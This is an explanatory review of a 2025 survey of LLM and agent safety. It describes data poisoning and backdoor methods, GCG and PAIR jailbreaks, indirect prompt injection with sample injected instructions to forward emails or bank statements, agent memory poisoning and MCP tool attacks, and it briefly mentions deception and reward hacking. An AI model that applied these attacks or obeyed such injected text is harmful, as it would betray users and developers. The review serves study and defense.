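# The "Full Stack Safety" Survey of Large Language Models and Agents (Wang et al., 2025)

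## What is the survey, and what does it mean by "full-stack" safety?

*A Comprehensive Survey in LLM (-Agent) Full Stack Safety*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), reviews research on how large language models cause harm, how people attack them and what defenders can do. A large language model, or LLM, is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to continue a passage piece by piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs. The first author is Kun Wang of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, with about a hundred co-authors. They posted version 1 on April 22, 2025, and version 4 on June 9, on arXiv, a public server where researchers share papers before peer review.

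As of December 2026, the survey does not seem to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. In March 2026, the publications page of the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute still listed it only as a preprint, with an early list of 76 authors.

Many surveys of LLM safety already existed by the spring of 2025, but Wang and colleagues argue that most of them cover only one phase of a model's life, such as fine-tuning or deployment. A reader could learn about tampered training data from one survey and attacks on chatbots from another, but would have to work out alone how a weakness introduced in one phase shows up in a later one. Wang and colleagues set out to cover all the phases together, and they describe their survey as the first to do so. It draws on more than 800 papers according to its abstract, or more than 900 according to its conclusion.

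The survey uses "full-stack" safety to mean treating safety problems systematically through the whole process of training a model, deploying it and turning it into a commercial product. The phrase comes from software engineering, where a full-stack developer works on everything from the database to the screen the user sees. It fits a little loosely here, because the layers of a software stack all run at the same time, whereas the survey's "stack" is mostly a sequence of stages. Only the part on agents looks like a stack in the ordinary sense, with tools, memory and other agents built on top of a model. The survey has no chapter on the chips or data centers underneath.

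### How a language model is made

The first stage is data. Developers gather text from websites, books and code, clean it, and increasingly add synthetic text generated by other models. The next stage is pre-training, the largest training run. The model predicts the next word or word fragment in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the correct prediction more likely. This repeats across the whole corpus. The resulting model has absorbed a lot of knowledge but does not yet reliably answer questions helpfully or refuse dangerous ones.

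Post-training supplies those habits. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model first imitates good answers written by people. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the LLM further to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The survey uses "alignment" to mean training a model to follow human preferences and refuse harmful requests. Other writers use the word more broadly, for the whole problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their designers intended.

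After a developer finishes a model, others often train it further. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset such as clinical notes. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's safety training, sometimes unintentionally, and "safety recovery" means repairing that damage. Model editing and unlearning are lighter ways to change a model. Model editing alters a small part of the parameters to correct a particular piece of knowledge, as in the survey's example of changing the Olympics host city from Tokyo to Paris. Unlearning tries to remove something, such as a person's private data, without retraining the model from scratch.

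Deployment is the stage when people use the model. The model's parameters normally stay fixed during this stage, so an attacker has to manipulate it through its inputs.

An agent reads much more than a chatbot does, and it can also take actions. Wang and colleagues define an agent as an interactive entity that uses an LLM to reason and make decisions, and that also has memory, tools and an environment. An agent that books travel might search for flights, look up the seat its user chose last time, and pay. Each addition to the LLM creates more ways for things to go wrong. Search results and stored notes can contain hostile text, and a mistake can lead to an unwanted purchase rather than just a bad answer. In a multi-agent system, where several agents exchange messages and share a task, one compromised agent can also mislead the rest.

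The boundaries between stages are partly a matter of convention. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) divides the same lifecycle into data, model, distribution and application, with 32 smaller stages inside them, and treats operations and governance as concerns that apply to all four. It also describes the lifecycle as a loop, since feedback from users of a deployed model can become training data for the next one, and hostile feedback can enter the training data this way. The survey discusses poisoned feedback too, but its chapters follow the stages in a linear order and leave readers to infer the loop.

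### Poisoning, backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Four kinds of attack recur throughout the survey, including data poisoning and backdoors. Data poisoning means planting examples in training data so that the model learns behavior the attacker wants. For example, a company might flood web forums with fake reviews so that future chatbots recommend its product. A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For example, a coding model might write secure programs until the prompt includes a certain made-up word, and then add a security hole.

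Poisoned data is a common way to install a backdoor, but an attacker with access to the parameters can also install one by model editing.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safety training should make it refuse. For example, a user might try to get bomb-making instructions by asking for them as a scene from a novel. Prompt injection is text that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, an assistant summarizing a web page might read the line "forward the user's emails to this address" and forward them. This is indirect prompt injection, because the text comes from outside content rather than from the user.

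Wang and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection by what the attacker is trying to bypass. A jailbreak targets the safety rules, while prompt injection can target any of the developer's instructions, including harmless ones. Tricking a translation bot into writing poems would therefore count as prompt injection, even though the output isn't dangerous. The categories overlap in practice, since following an injected instruction may well break the safety rules.

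### How the taxonomy works

The survey sorts problems mainly by the stage at which they arise, which can be far from the stage at which anyone notices them. For example, if someone corrupts the human ratings used in alignment, the harm appears only when the public uses the model, but the attack belongs under data.

The data chapter covers the text used for pre-training, fine-tuning and alignment, then synthetic data, which can pass one model's errors, biases and memorized personal details to the next. The short pre-training chapter that follows covers only what developers do to their own corpus, such as filtering out harmful pages or labeling toxic ones, because the survey holds that this phase "typically does not involve active adversarial attacks." The data chapter covers attackers who plant pages in that corpus.

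The post-training chapter covers harmful fine-tuning and the defenses against it. It ends with a long, forward-looking discussion of subtler failures, including deception and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Model editing and unlearning come next, though the survey is inconsistent about where they belong. It describes them as adjustments made during deployment, then says it will cover them under fine-tuning, and then gives them their own chapter.

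Nearly half of the main text covers deployment, starting with a single model, then a single agent, and then groups of agents and the channels through which they communicate. The last stage, commercial applications, takes up about two pages and covers the concerns companies face once a model is a product.

Within most stages, the survey further divides research into attacks, defenses and evaluation (the metrics and test sets used to measure whether an attack or defense works). Some chapters follow this division much more closely than others.

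| Part of the survey | How the material divides |
| --- | --- |
| Data | By the training phase that uses the data, then synthetic data |
| Pre-training | Filtering the corpus; adding to it or labeling it |
| Post-training | Attack, defense, evaluation |
| Model editing | Attack, defense |
| Unlearning | Methods that change the parameters; methods that leave them alone |
| Deployment of a single model | Attack, defense, evaluation |
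| Single agents | Attack and defense for tools and for memory; perception, reasoning and action for the environment |
| Multi-agent systems and agent communication | Attack, defense |
| Commercial applications | By type of concern |

Evaluation for agents of every kind sits in one shared section at the end of the deployment chapter.

Wang and colleagues classify attacks by where the attacker intervenes. For example, AgentPoison is an attack on agents that look up stored information before they answer. The attacker adds malicious entries to the agent's long-term memory and designs a trigger that makes the agent likely to retrieve them. Because the target is an agent's memory, the survey places the paper under deployment, then single agents, then memory, where it is listed on the attack side under memory poisoning. A survey organized by technique might put it beside attacks on training data,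 because it is both a poisoning attack and a backdoor.

The survey covers some papers and topics in more than one place. Prompt Infection, a prompt injection that copies itself from agent to agent, appears under attacks on single models, attacks on multi-agent systems, and attacks on agent communication. Poisoned fine-tuning data appears in the data chapter and again under post-training. This overlap is probably unavoidable in any scheme that sorts by stage, because an attack can start in one stage and depend on another. As a result, a reader who wants everything on one technique has to look in several chapters.

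### Safety and security in one frame

The survey treats safety and security together. Security work starts with an adversary's identity, access and goals. Safety here concerns harmful behavior whatever its cause, and often there is no adversary. For example, a medical assistant can hurt a patient by recommending an unverified treatment based on evidence it made up.

Joining the two brings in many topics that a catalog of attacks would leave out. The survey treats hallucination, the production of fluent but false statements, as a risk of synthetic data, something to test for at deployment, and a leading concern for commercial products. It discusses bias in the same three contexts, for instance in tools that help decide whom to hire. It covers copyright because a model may reproduce protected text or code from its training data. The section on applications adds privacy, social responsibility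 and regulatory compliance. The discussion of robustness covers ordinary difficulties such as typos, paraphrases and newly coined words as well as deliberate attacks.

The survey covers so much that its taxonomy doesn't fit every topic. "Attack, defense, evaluation" is a security researcher's scheme, and it suits jailbreaks very well, since they involve an attacker, a filter meant to stop the attack, and an attack success rate (the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behavior). It fits hallucination and copyright less well, because hallucination has no attacker and copyright has no success rate. The survey drops the scheme in the parts that deal most directly with such problems (synthetic data, pre-training, and commercial applications), and two of those parts are among its shortest.

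### The four research directions

Most chapters end with their own roadmap, and near the end of the survey Wang and colleagues identify four directions for future work. One is data generation, where they want ways to make synthetic data safe and to automate its production, because they regard reliable data as the basis of everything trained on it. Another is post-training, where they call for secure fine-tuning and alignment and expect more work on aligning models to several objectives at once.

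Wang et al. hope that model editing and unlearning will let models take in new knowledge continuously and efficiently. They suggest that such techniques might surpass stochastic gradient descent, the family of methods that developers now use to train neural networks, but they give no argument for so large a claim. They add that a model that is easy to update also needs protection against updates that would make it malicious.

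The remaining direction is agents, which Wang et al. treat as the final stage of deployment. They call for protecting an agent's tools and memory, and for more study of agents that operate websites and computers.

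## How does it sort attacks and defenses while a model is being built?

People with no access to a model's parameters can still shape its behavior by poisoning the data for pre-training, fine-tuning or alignment.

### Poisoned training data

Pre-training draws on the public web, where anyone can edit a Wikipedia page or upload code. In one experiment the survey cites, researchers changed a single variable or function name in the training data of a code search model. This lifted insecure code into the top 11% of the model's results.

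Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, and companies often collect them from contractors, volunteers or public repositories. To test how well an attacker can exploit this, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, poisoned 1% of a set of 52,000 examples so that a model would insert a particular line of code whenever a request concerned Python. Three small models inserted the line in 64% to 72% of their answers to Python requests, but in no more than 1.5% of answers on comparable topics. The survey also covers federated fine-tuning, in which many participants train on their own private data and pool the results, so nobody can inspect all the examples.

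Alignment uses preference data, which consists of pairs of answers labeled with the one a person preferred. RankPoison, an attack from the paper *RLHFPoison* (2023), changes only the labels. If someone asks for the boiling point of water at sea level, for example, one answer might be "100 °C", and the other might say the same after three paragraphs on the history of thermometers. The rater prefers the short one. The attacker searches the dataset for pairs like this, where the preferred answer is shorter, and swaps the labels. The reward model, which learns to predict people's ratings, now trains on more pairs in which the longer answer is labeled as better, so it gives long answers higher scores. The LLM is trained on those scores and learns to write long answers.

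Longer answers take more computation to produce, and Wang and colleagues say the change could also lead to harmful behavior, though they don't explain how. The attack is hard to spot because every answer in the dataset is still ordinary, so a filter for harmful text would find nothing. Long answers aren't clear evidence of an attack either, since reward models tend to favor them even without an attacker, as the survey notes elsewhere.

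### How much poison an attacker needs

According to the survey, poisoning as little as 0.1% of the pre-training data can have lasting effects on a model, even after extensive fine-tuning. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), one of two papers it cites for this, planted backdoors at that rate in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

In a corpus of a trillion tokens (words or word fragments), 0.1% is a billion tokens, or about 600,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. An attacker might still be able to poison that much. One estimate from 2023 is that vandals could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a large open dataset for pre-training. But if attacks require a fixed percentage of the data, they get harder as datasets grow.

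*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models don't take many more poisoned documents to backdoor than smaller ones. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, pre-trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. If the backdoor worked, the model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

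One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 13-billion-parameter models trained on 260 billion tokens, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of them, about 600 times less than 0.1%.

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success rate.

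So the survey's figure correctly reports what one experiment achieved, but it makes poisoning look much harder than it is. A count of documents describes the threat better than a percentage does.

There is less evidence that the effect is "lasting." Souly and colleagues did not put their pre-trained models through realistic post-training, and they call earlier findings on whether backdoors survive it inconclusive. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Producing gibberish is also a very simple behavior to teach, and these experiments don't show whether 250 documents could plant something subtler or would still be enough for a model trained on a trillion tokens.

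These results make it harder to accept the survey's reason for leaving attackers out of its pre-training chapter. The reason makes sense for the training run itself, which takes place on the developer's own computers, but the attacker acts before that run begins.

The omission could mislead a reader who turns straight to that chapter. The filters it reviews screen for pornography, toxic language and personal details, so a harmless-looking page with an odd phrase could pass all of them. The advice on catching poisoned data, such as verifying sources and watching for anomalies, takes up only a few sentences in the data chapter.

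### Filtering and adding to pre-training data

Rule-based filters use lists of banned websites and words, along with hand-written rules. The developers of InternLM2, a Chinese model, compiled a list of 13 million unsafe domains. These filters are fast but crude, since a banned word can also appear in a medical textbook. Model-based filters use a trained classifier to judge a page's content, as OpenAI did to remove erotic text from GPT-4's training data.

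The survey also has a category for "blackbox" filtering, where a developer applies a company policy or a moderation service without publishing the criteria. This category is based on what a company discloses rather than how its filter works, so a blackbox filter may well be a blocklist or a classifier.

Developers can also add examples of safe behavior to the training data. TigerBot's developers used 40,000 such demonstrations, written or checked by people, in both pre-training and alignment. Another option is to label toxic text instead of deleting it. Google added special tokens to part of PaLM 2's training data to mark how toxic each passage was, and the same tokens could later be used to control toxicity.

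Wang and colleagues question whether adding such data is worthwhile, because some research suggests that safety training works better after pre-training. They are more hopeful about filtering, but say that nobody has yet shown how to combine these methods to make a model safe from the start.

A few months later, in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering by pre-training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pre-training documents. The stricter version discarded every flagged document. A milder version used a classifier to keep the harmless ones in the last part of training. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

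The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing material. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times more than comparison models with post-training safeguards. The filtered models showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of harmful material.

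The protection fails when someone gives the model the missing information. The filtered models answered well when given a scientific abstract that contained the answer, and an agent with a search tool might find such text by itself. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defenses held up when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and gave it the information. The tests also relied on exam-style questions, which only roughly measure whether a model could help someone cause harm.

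I think these experiments are strong evidence that safety work during pre-training can be worthwhile. They don't resolve the survey's narrower doubt about adding data, though one of them slightly supports it. O'Brien and colleagues mixed in documents with false information about biological threats and found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. But this is weak evidence about adding demonstrations of safe behavior, which are very different from false facts.

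### How fine-tuning undoes alignment

Research reviewed by Li and colleagues suggests that current alignment mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. An aligned model is very likely to start its reply to a dangerous request with something like "I'm sorry", but once an answer is under way, the model is about as likely as an unaligned one to continue with harmful text. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the parameters to fit new examples and does nothing to protect the refusals. If the new examples teach the model to answer directly, it can stop refusing while keeping the harmful knowledge.

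Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also break a model's alignment. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two small aligned models on ten everyday questions and answers, on subjects such as building a birdhouse, in a two-stage procedure meant to break alignment. The share of harmful requests refused fell from 74% to 6% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 100% to 22% for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct. A company that screens its customers' fine-tuning data for harmful content would probably not flag those ten examples.

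The survey groups defenses by when they act. Vaccine builds on the finding that harmful fine-tuning shifts a model's internal representations of its safety examples. During alignment, it disturbs those representations in whatever way does the most damage and trains the model to respond safely anyway. The survey's scheme would therefore put Vaccine under alignment, but the survey lists it among fine-tuning defenses.

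Defenses that act during fine-tuning take several approaches:

- **Regularization** limits how far the model can move from its aligned state. SaLoRA does this for LoRA, a cheap kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaves the original parameters alone. It restricts the adapter to changes that don't disturb the model's safety features.
- **Data mixing** keeps safety examples in the training. Lisa alternates between the user's data and safety data, with a penalty for moving too far at each switch.
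- **Detection** looks for harmful examples in the user's data. SEAL learns to rank the examples by safety and gives the harmful ones less weight.

In tests by Li and colleagues, SaLoRA and Lisa reduced the damage, but the models still gave harmful responses most of the time. When 5% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct complied with 96% of harmful requests after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning and 84% with SaLoRA. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the figures were 94% and 88%. In a separate test with 200 harmful examples among 2,000, Lisa lowered the share of harmful outputs from about 90% to 78% on the same two models.

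Safety recovery comes after fine-tuning. Antidote, for example, uses a set of harmful prompts and responses to score how much each parameter contributes to harmful output, then sets the highest-scoring parameters to zero. Its developers found that it works about equally well however long or aggressively the user fine-tuned the model, unlike many defenses that act earlier.

### Editing and unlearning

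The leading editing methods first locate the parameters that store a particular association, then rewrite only those. Attacks such as BadEdit use this to link a trigger to a harmful output, with only about 15 examples, while defenses such as DINM use it to alter the parameters behind toxic output, making a model harder to jailbreak. Unlearning often trains the model to get worse at predicting the text it should forget. Other unlearning methods filter the output or add instructions to the prompt without changing the parameters, so the model still has the knowledge. To guarantee that the knowledge is gone, developers generally have to retrain the model without the unwanted data. Wang and colleagues found no defense designed specifically against editing attacks. Li and colleagues tested BadEdit against three defenses designed for harmful fine-tuning, with mixed results. In one case, a defense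 called Vaccine raised the attack's success rate from 21% to 40%.

### Testing defenses against attacks from other stages

Li and colleagues also tested whether a defense at one stage protects against an attack at another. They used five models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Two were Instruct versions, which have had safety training, and three were base versions, which have not.

One of the attacks, BackdoorUnalign, fine-tunes a model on 440 examples, 20 of which contain a long quotation in the style of Shakespeare. The model then answers harmful requests when the quotation is present and is meant to refuse them otherwise. In another attack, LoRATK, the attacker merges a backdoored adapter with a useful one and shares the result online for others to download.

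The researchers tried to repair the models with two recovery methods, Antidote and Safe LoRA. Safe LoRA compares the base and aligned versions of a model to estimate the direction of parameter changes that makes it safer. It then corrects the parts of the adapter that deviate most from that direction.

The table shows each attack's success rate before and after the repair. LoRATK has two results per model because the researchers tested two kinds of trigger.

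| Model | BackdoorUnalign, repaired with Antidote | BackdoorUnalign, repaired with Safe LoRA | LoRATK, repaired with Safe LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1B base | 94% → 100% | 100% → 100% | Not tested |
| Llama 3B base | 64% → 98% | 74% → 62% | Not tested |
| Llama 3B Instruct | 84% → 44% | 80% → 70% | 95% → 91%; 96% → 93% |
| Qwen 4B base | 70% → 70% | 62% → 36% | Not tested |
| Qwen 4B Instruct | 4% → 6% | 8% → 0% | 91% → 91%; 90% → 87% |

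The BackdoorUnalign tests used only 50 harmful requests, so differences of a few points mean little. Antidote clearly helped only one model, and it seriously harmed the Llama 3B base model, which went from answering 4% of harmful requests without a trigger to answering 88%. Safe LoRA was more consistent, but most of the backdoor usually survived. It did almost nothing against LoRATK. Li and colleagues suggest this is because LoRATK hides its backdoor in a different part of the network from the safety features Safe LoRA relies on.

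More safety training also gave uneven results. After the models were trained on 50 refusals, BackdoorUnalign's success rate fell from 56% to 6% on Qwen 4B Instruct but rose from 82% to 88% on Llama 3B Instruct.

The researchers also tried to detect the trigger with BEAT, which attaches a harmful test question to each input and checks whether the model becomes less likely to refuse the question. BEAT's developers had reported near-perfect results on larger models. Here it found a signal only on Llama 3B Instruct, where it caught 2% of the inputs with a trigger while wrongly flagging 5% of clean inputs, which is worse than random guessing.

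Li and colleagues conclude that defenses built for one stage rarely work against attacks from another. Their results fit that conclusion, but I doubt that the stage is the main reason. Antidote and Safe LoRA are supposed to run after a fine-tuning attack, so they were used at the right stage against BackdoorUnalign. The mismatch was in the type of damage, because these methods aim to restore refusals in general, and BackdoorUnalign hides its harmful behavior behind a trigger.

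Both methods also did badly against EmbedX, an attack from the same phase as the defenses. EmbedX hides its trigger in the layer that turns tokens into numbers, which neither method repairs. Safe LoRA eliminated that backdoor in one of six tests, and Antidote had almost no effect in any of its six tests on Llama models. In these experiments, knowing where the backdoor was in the network, and whether the model had any safety training to restore, would have been more useful to a defender than knowing the stage of the attack.

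## How does it sort attacks and defenses for deployed models and agents?

Wang and colleagues sort attacks on a finished model into six classes, which differ in what the attacker wants and how much access the attack needs.

| Attack | What the attacker wants | Access it usually takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model extraction | A copy of the model, or of part of it | Many queries; some methods need published parameters |
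| Membership inference | To learn whether a particular text was in the training data | Queries, often with the probability the model gives each word |
| Jailbreak | Content the model should refuse to produce | A chat window; gradient-based methods need the parameters |
| Prompt injection | To replace someone else's instructions with the attacker's | A way to get text in front of the model |
| Data extraction | Private text the model memorized in training | Queries, often a great many |
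| Prompt stealing | The prompt behind someone else's product | Samples of the output |

The survey labels most of these methods "black-box", meaning the attacker can't see the parameters. The label can make an attack sound easier than it is. For example, a membership test called MIN-K% PROB counts as black-box, but it needs word probabilities that many chatbots don't provide.

### Stealing models, data and prompts

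Model extraction can target a whole model or only part of it. In one attack, researchers recovered a single layer of commercial models by querying them. Another attack reconstructed an original model's parameters from fine-tuned versions of it, so a company that publishes only the fine-tuned versions may also expose the original.

A novelist could use membership inference to check whether a company trained on a particular book, and an attacker could use it to learn whether a patient's record was in a hospital's fine-tuning data. One such method, MIN-K% PROB, looks at the words in a passage to which the model assigns the lowest probabilities. If even those probabilities aren't very low, the model was probably trained on the passage.

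The survey's data chapter reports that such tests barely beat random guessing in most settings, across models of different sizes. One explanation is that developers train models on enormous corpora and show them most passages only about once, which leaves little trace of any single passage. Some apparent successes may have come from badly chosen test data. For example, if the passages from the training set are older than the others, a test can separate them by their dates. One group of researchers built an attack that judges the text without using the model.

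The deployment chapter describes more than a dozen of these tests but spends only a line or two on their poor results, so a reader who starts there could miss how weak they are. The risk is higher for text that appears many times in the training data, which is easier to recognize. It is also higher when a chatbot looks things up in a private document store, because an attacker can sometimes just ask whether a document is there.

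Data extraction builds on membership inference. The attacker gets the model to generate a lot of text, then ranks the passages by how likely the model is to have memorized them. This can work even when membership tests are weak on average, because the attacker needs to recover only a few real names or email addresses.

Prompt stealing exists because good prompts take work to write and people sell them. Sellers show sample outputs to attract buyers, and an attacker can train a model to reconstruct the prompt from those samples.

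### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The survey divides jailbreaks by how the attacker finds the wording. In a strategy-based jailbreak, the attacker inserts the harmful request into a fixed template, such as a role-play, a cipher or a translation into a language with little training data.

An optimization-based jailbreak revises a prompt step by step. GCG, a gradient-based method, adds a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request. It uses the model's parameters to estimate which replacement tokens would make the answer more likely to begin with a word like "Sure", because a model that starts by agreeing will often go on to fulfill the request. It swaps in the best tokens it finds and repeats the process, which usually produces a string of gibberish.

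PAIR uses other LLMs to revise the prompt and doesn't need access to the target model's parameters. One LLM writes a prompt, a second scores how close the target's answer came to what the attacker wanted, and the first revises the prompt using that feedback. Strategy-based and optimization-based attacks have since become harder to separate, because programs such as AutoDAN-Turbo use an LLM to discover new strategies automatically.

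*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested four families of automated jailbreak on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests. Three judge models voted on every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks, but the paper warns that overall rates understate the remaining weaknesses.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction into the model's input, for instance to make a company's chatbot reveal its hidden prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the instruction comes from outside content, such as a web page, software package, image or audio recording. Indirect injection is especially dangerous for agents because the victim is often an innocent user whose accounts the agent can access.

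An attacker can also use training to make a model more vulnerable to prompt injection after release, as in PoisonedAlign, which adds malicious examples to the model's alignment data.

### One email and four layers of defense

Wang and colleagues point out that real systems combine several layers of defense rather than pairing each attack with its own defense. The survey groups these layers into input checks, output filters, prompt design and system controls.

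Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize the morning's email. One message looks like an invoice, but a paragraph near the bottom contains an instruction for the assistant to send the user's bank statements to an outside address.

**Input checks** examine the email before the model reads it. One common check measures perplexity, or how unlikely a passage is according to a language model. It can catch the gibberish that GCG produces, but this email passes because it is in fluent English. Paraphrasing the email would break up a tuned string of tokens, but it would probably preserve the instruction, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. A check that analyzes intent has a better chance of catching the email, since an invoice shouldn't contain instructions for an assistant.

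**Prompt design** changes how the system presents the email to the model. A technique called Spotlighting marks the text as coming from an outside source, so the model is less likely to treat it as a command from the user. But the model still receives the hostile paragraph and may follow it.

**Output filters** check what the model produces. Many look for toxic language or dangerous information, so they would miss a polite message with a bank statement attached. A rule against sending financial documents would stop it, but only if someone thought to write that rule and the filter checks the assistant's actions as well as its text.

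**System controls** limit what the assistant can do even when the attack has fooled it. The system might ask the user to approve any message to a new address, or separate the component that reads untrusted mail from the one that can send messages. This is probably the most dependable of these layers, because it can work even if the attack goes undetected.

The survey's account of system controls is muddled. It covers access policies and isolation but also lists Petals, Medusa and other systems that make models run faster or more efficiently, without explaining how they would stop an attacker. It lists Spotlighting under both system controls and prompt design.

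### Tools, memory and environment

Attackers can misuse an agent's tools to harm other people, for example by breaking into websites, or turn the tools against the agent's own user. ToolCommander, the attack in *From Allies to Adversaries* (2024), targets the user. The attacker adds a malicious tool to a platform where agents choose their tools, and the tool steals users' queries. The attacker then uses the stolen queries to manipulate which tools the agents select. This can keep an agent from using the tools it needs or make it call unnecessary ones.

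The attack assumes a platform that does little to vet uploads, and an inspection could reveal the malicious tools. One defense in the survey, AgentGuard, uses an LLM to look for unsafe sequences of tool calls and write rules against them.

Attackers can poison an agent's long-term memory, which lasts from one task to the next, or extract private information from it. They can also exploit its short-term memory, which holds the current conversation, by using a series of messages to get the agent to break its safety rules.

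*AgentPoison* (2024) tested memory poisoning on three agents, for driving, question answering and health records. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average for each agent, with less than 0.1% of stored entries poisoned. Normal performance fell by less than 1%, so a user would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

AgentPoison assumes the attacker can add entries to the store. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), the attacker can only tamper with what a tool returns during one session. When the session ends, the memory system saves information from it, which may include the poison. The agent can then retrieve the poison in later sessions without further action from the attacker. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) examines the same route and notes that research on defenses has concentrated on attacks like AgentPoison.

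The survey divides an agent's contact with its environment into perception, reasoning and action. For example, manipulated data could mislead a financial agent's perception, while a factory agent's reasoning could produce a hazardous plan. The survey discusses attackers less here than in its sections on tools and memory. Some of the papers it cites are about making other systems safer. One of them, ChatScene, turns written descriptions into simulations for self-driving cars.

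### Groups of agents and the messages between them

The survey sorts attacks on multi-agent systems into three classes, including transmissive and interference attacks. **Transmissive attacks** spread from agent to agent. Agent Smith does this with images that look harmless, and CORBA spreads instructions that keep agents busy and drain computing power. **Interference attacks** disrupt messages between agents. In Agent-in-the-Middle, the attacker intercepts and changes the messages.

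**Strategic attacks** involve malicious agents that cooperate or improve their methods over time. In one experiment, such agents joined a debate and tried to persuade the others. The survey also recommends debate as a defense; the idea is that several agents arguing or voting will catch a bad answer. Debate can help only if the honest agents are hard to persuade. The survey reports that one study used it to reduce toxic output, with marginal improvements. Another defense, G-Safeguard, treats the agents as a network and looks for anomalies in their conversation patterns.

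Changes to a system's design may help more. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 kinds of prompt injection on a system of six agents. Four architectural defenses together cut the attacks' success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%.

Agents increasingly communicate through shared protocols. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent connects agents to each other. The survey sorts attacks on communication by whether they target the channel, the content of the messages, or the way groups of agents interact.

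It also lists several attacks without explaining them, including shadowing, naming attacks and rug pulls. In MCP, shadowing means that one tool's description changes how the agent uses another, trusted tool. A naming attack gives a malicious tool or server a name that resembles a trusted one. In a rug pull, a tool behaves well until the user has approved it and then changes.

The survey's protocol defenses include encryption, identity checks and managed registries of approved tools. These would help against impostors and eavesdroppers, but they would do little to stop a genuine agent from passing on malicious instructions it read on a web page, because the message comes from a trusted sender.

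### One study in three places

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) found that a self-copying prompt can spread among agents even when they don't share all their messages. The survey puts this study in three places, and each is reasonable because the attack works by injection, targets a group of agents, and travels inside their messages.

The main problem for readers is that none of the three entries describes the study fully. One describes the prompts as replicating, another lists harms such as data theft and scams, and the third cites the study by number as an example of injection. All three omit LLM Tagging, a defense proposed by Lee and Tiwari that labels messages from other agents. They found that it significantly limited the spread when combined with existing safeguards. A reader counting entries could also mistake this one attack for three.

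The attack in *MemoryDojo* would be just as hard to file under one heading, since it starts as an indirect injection through a tool and ends as memory poisoning. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* cites a count of at least 21 documented attacks that pass through four or more steps of a seven-step model of prompt injection. But the survey could have described each study fully in one place and pointed to it from the others. It could also have tagged every attack by method, entry point and target, so readers could search by any of them.

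### What the benchmarks measure

AgentDojo and AgentHarm, two benchmarks in the survey, test for different dangers. In AgentDojo, an honest user gives the agent realistic tasks, such as managing email or banking, in a simulated environment that changes as the agent acts. A hostile third party injects instructions into some of the data the agent reads. The benchmark measures whether the agent still does the user's task and whether it carries out the attacker's.

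In AgentHarm, the user is malicious. The benchmark gives an agent 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories of harm. Each task requires several steps with synthetic tools, and a detailed rubric scores how far the agent complies. An agent could refuse every AgentHarm task and still do badly on AgentDojo, because refusing a malicious request is a different skill from noticing that an invoice contains instructions from someone other than the user.

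Newer tests of prompt injection often give the attacker several tries. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The Decoder reported that attackers allowed 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. In a separate test of Opus 5 as a browser agent in Anthropic's own software, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Anthropic has since released newer models.

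Attack success depends heavily on the number of attempts. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, covered in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time. The measured 63% suggests that the model resisted some attacks consistently and was much weaker against others.

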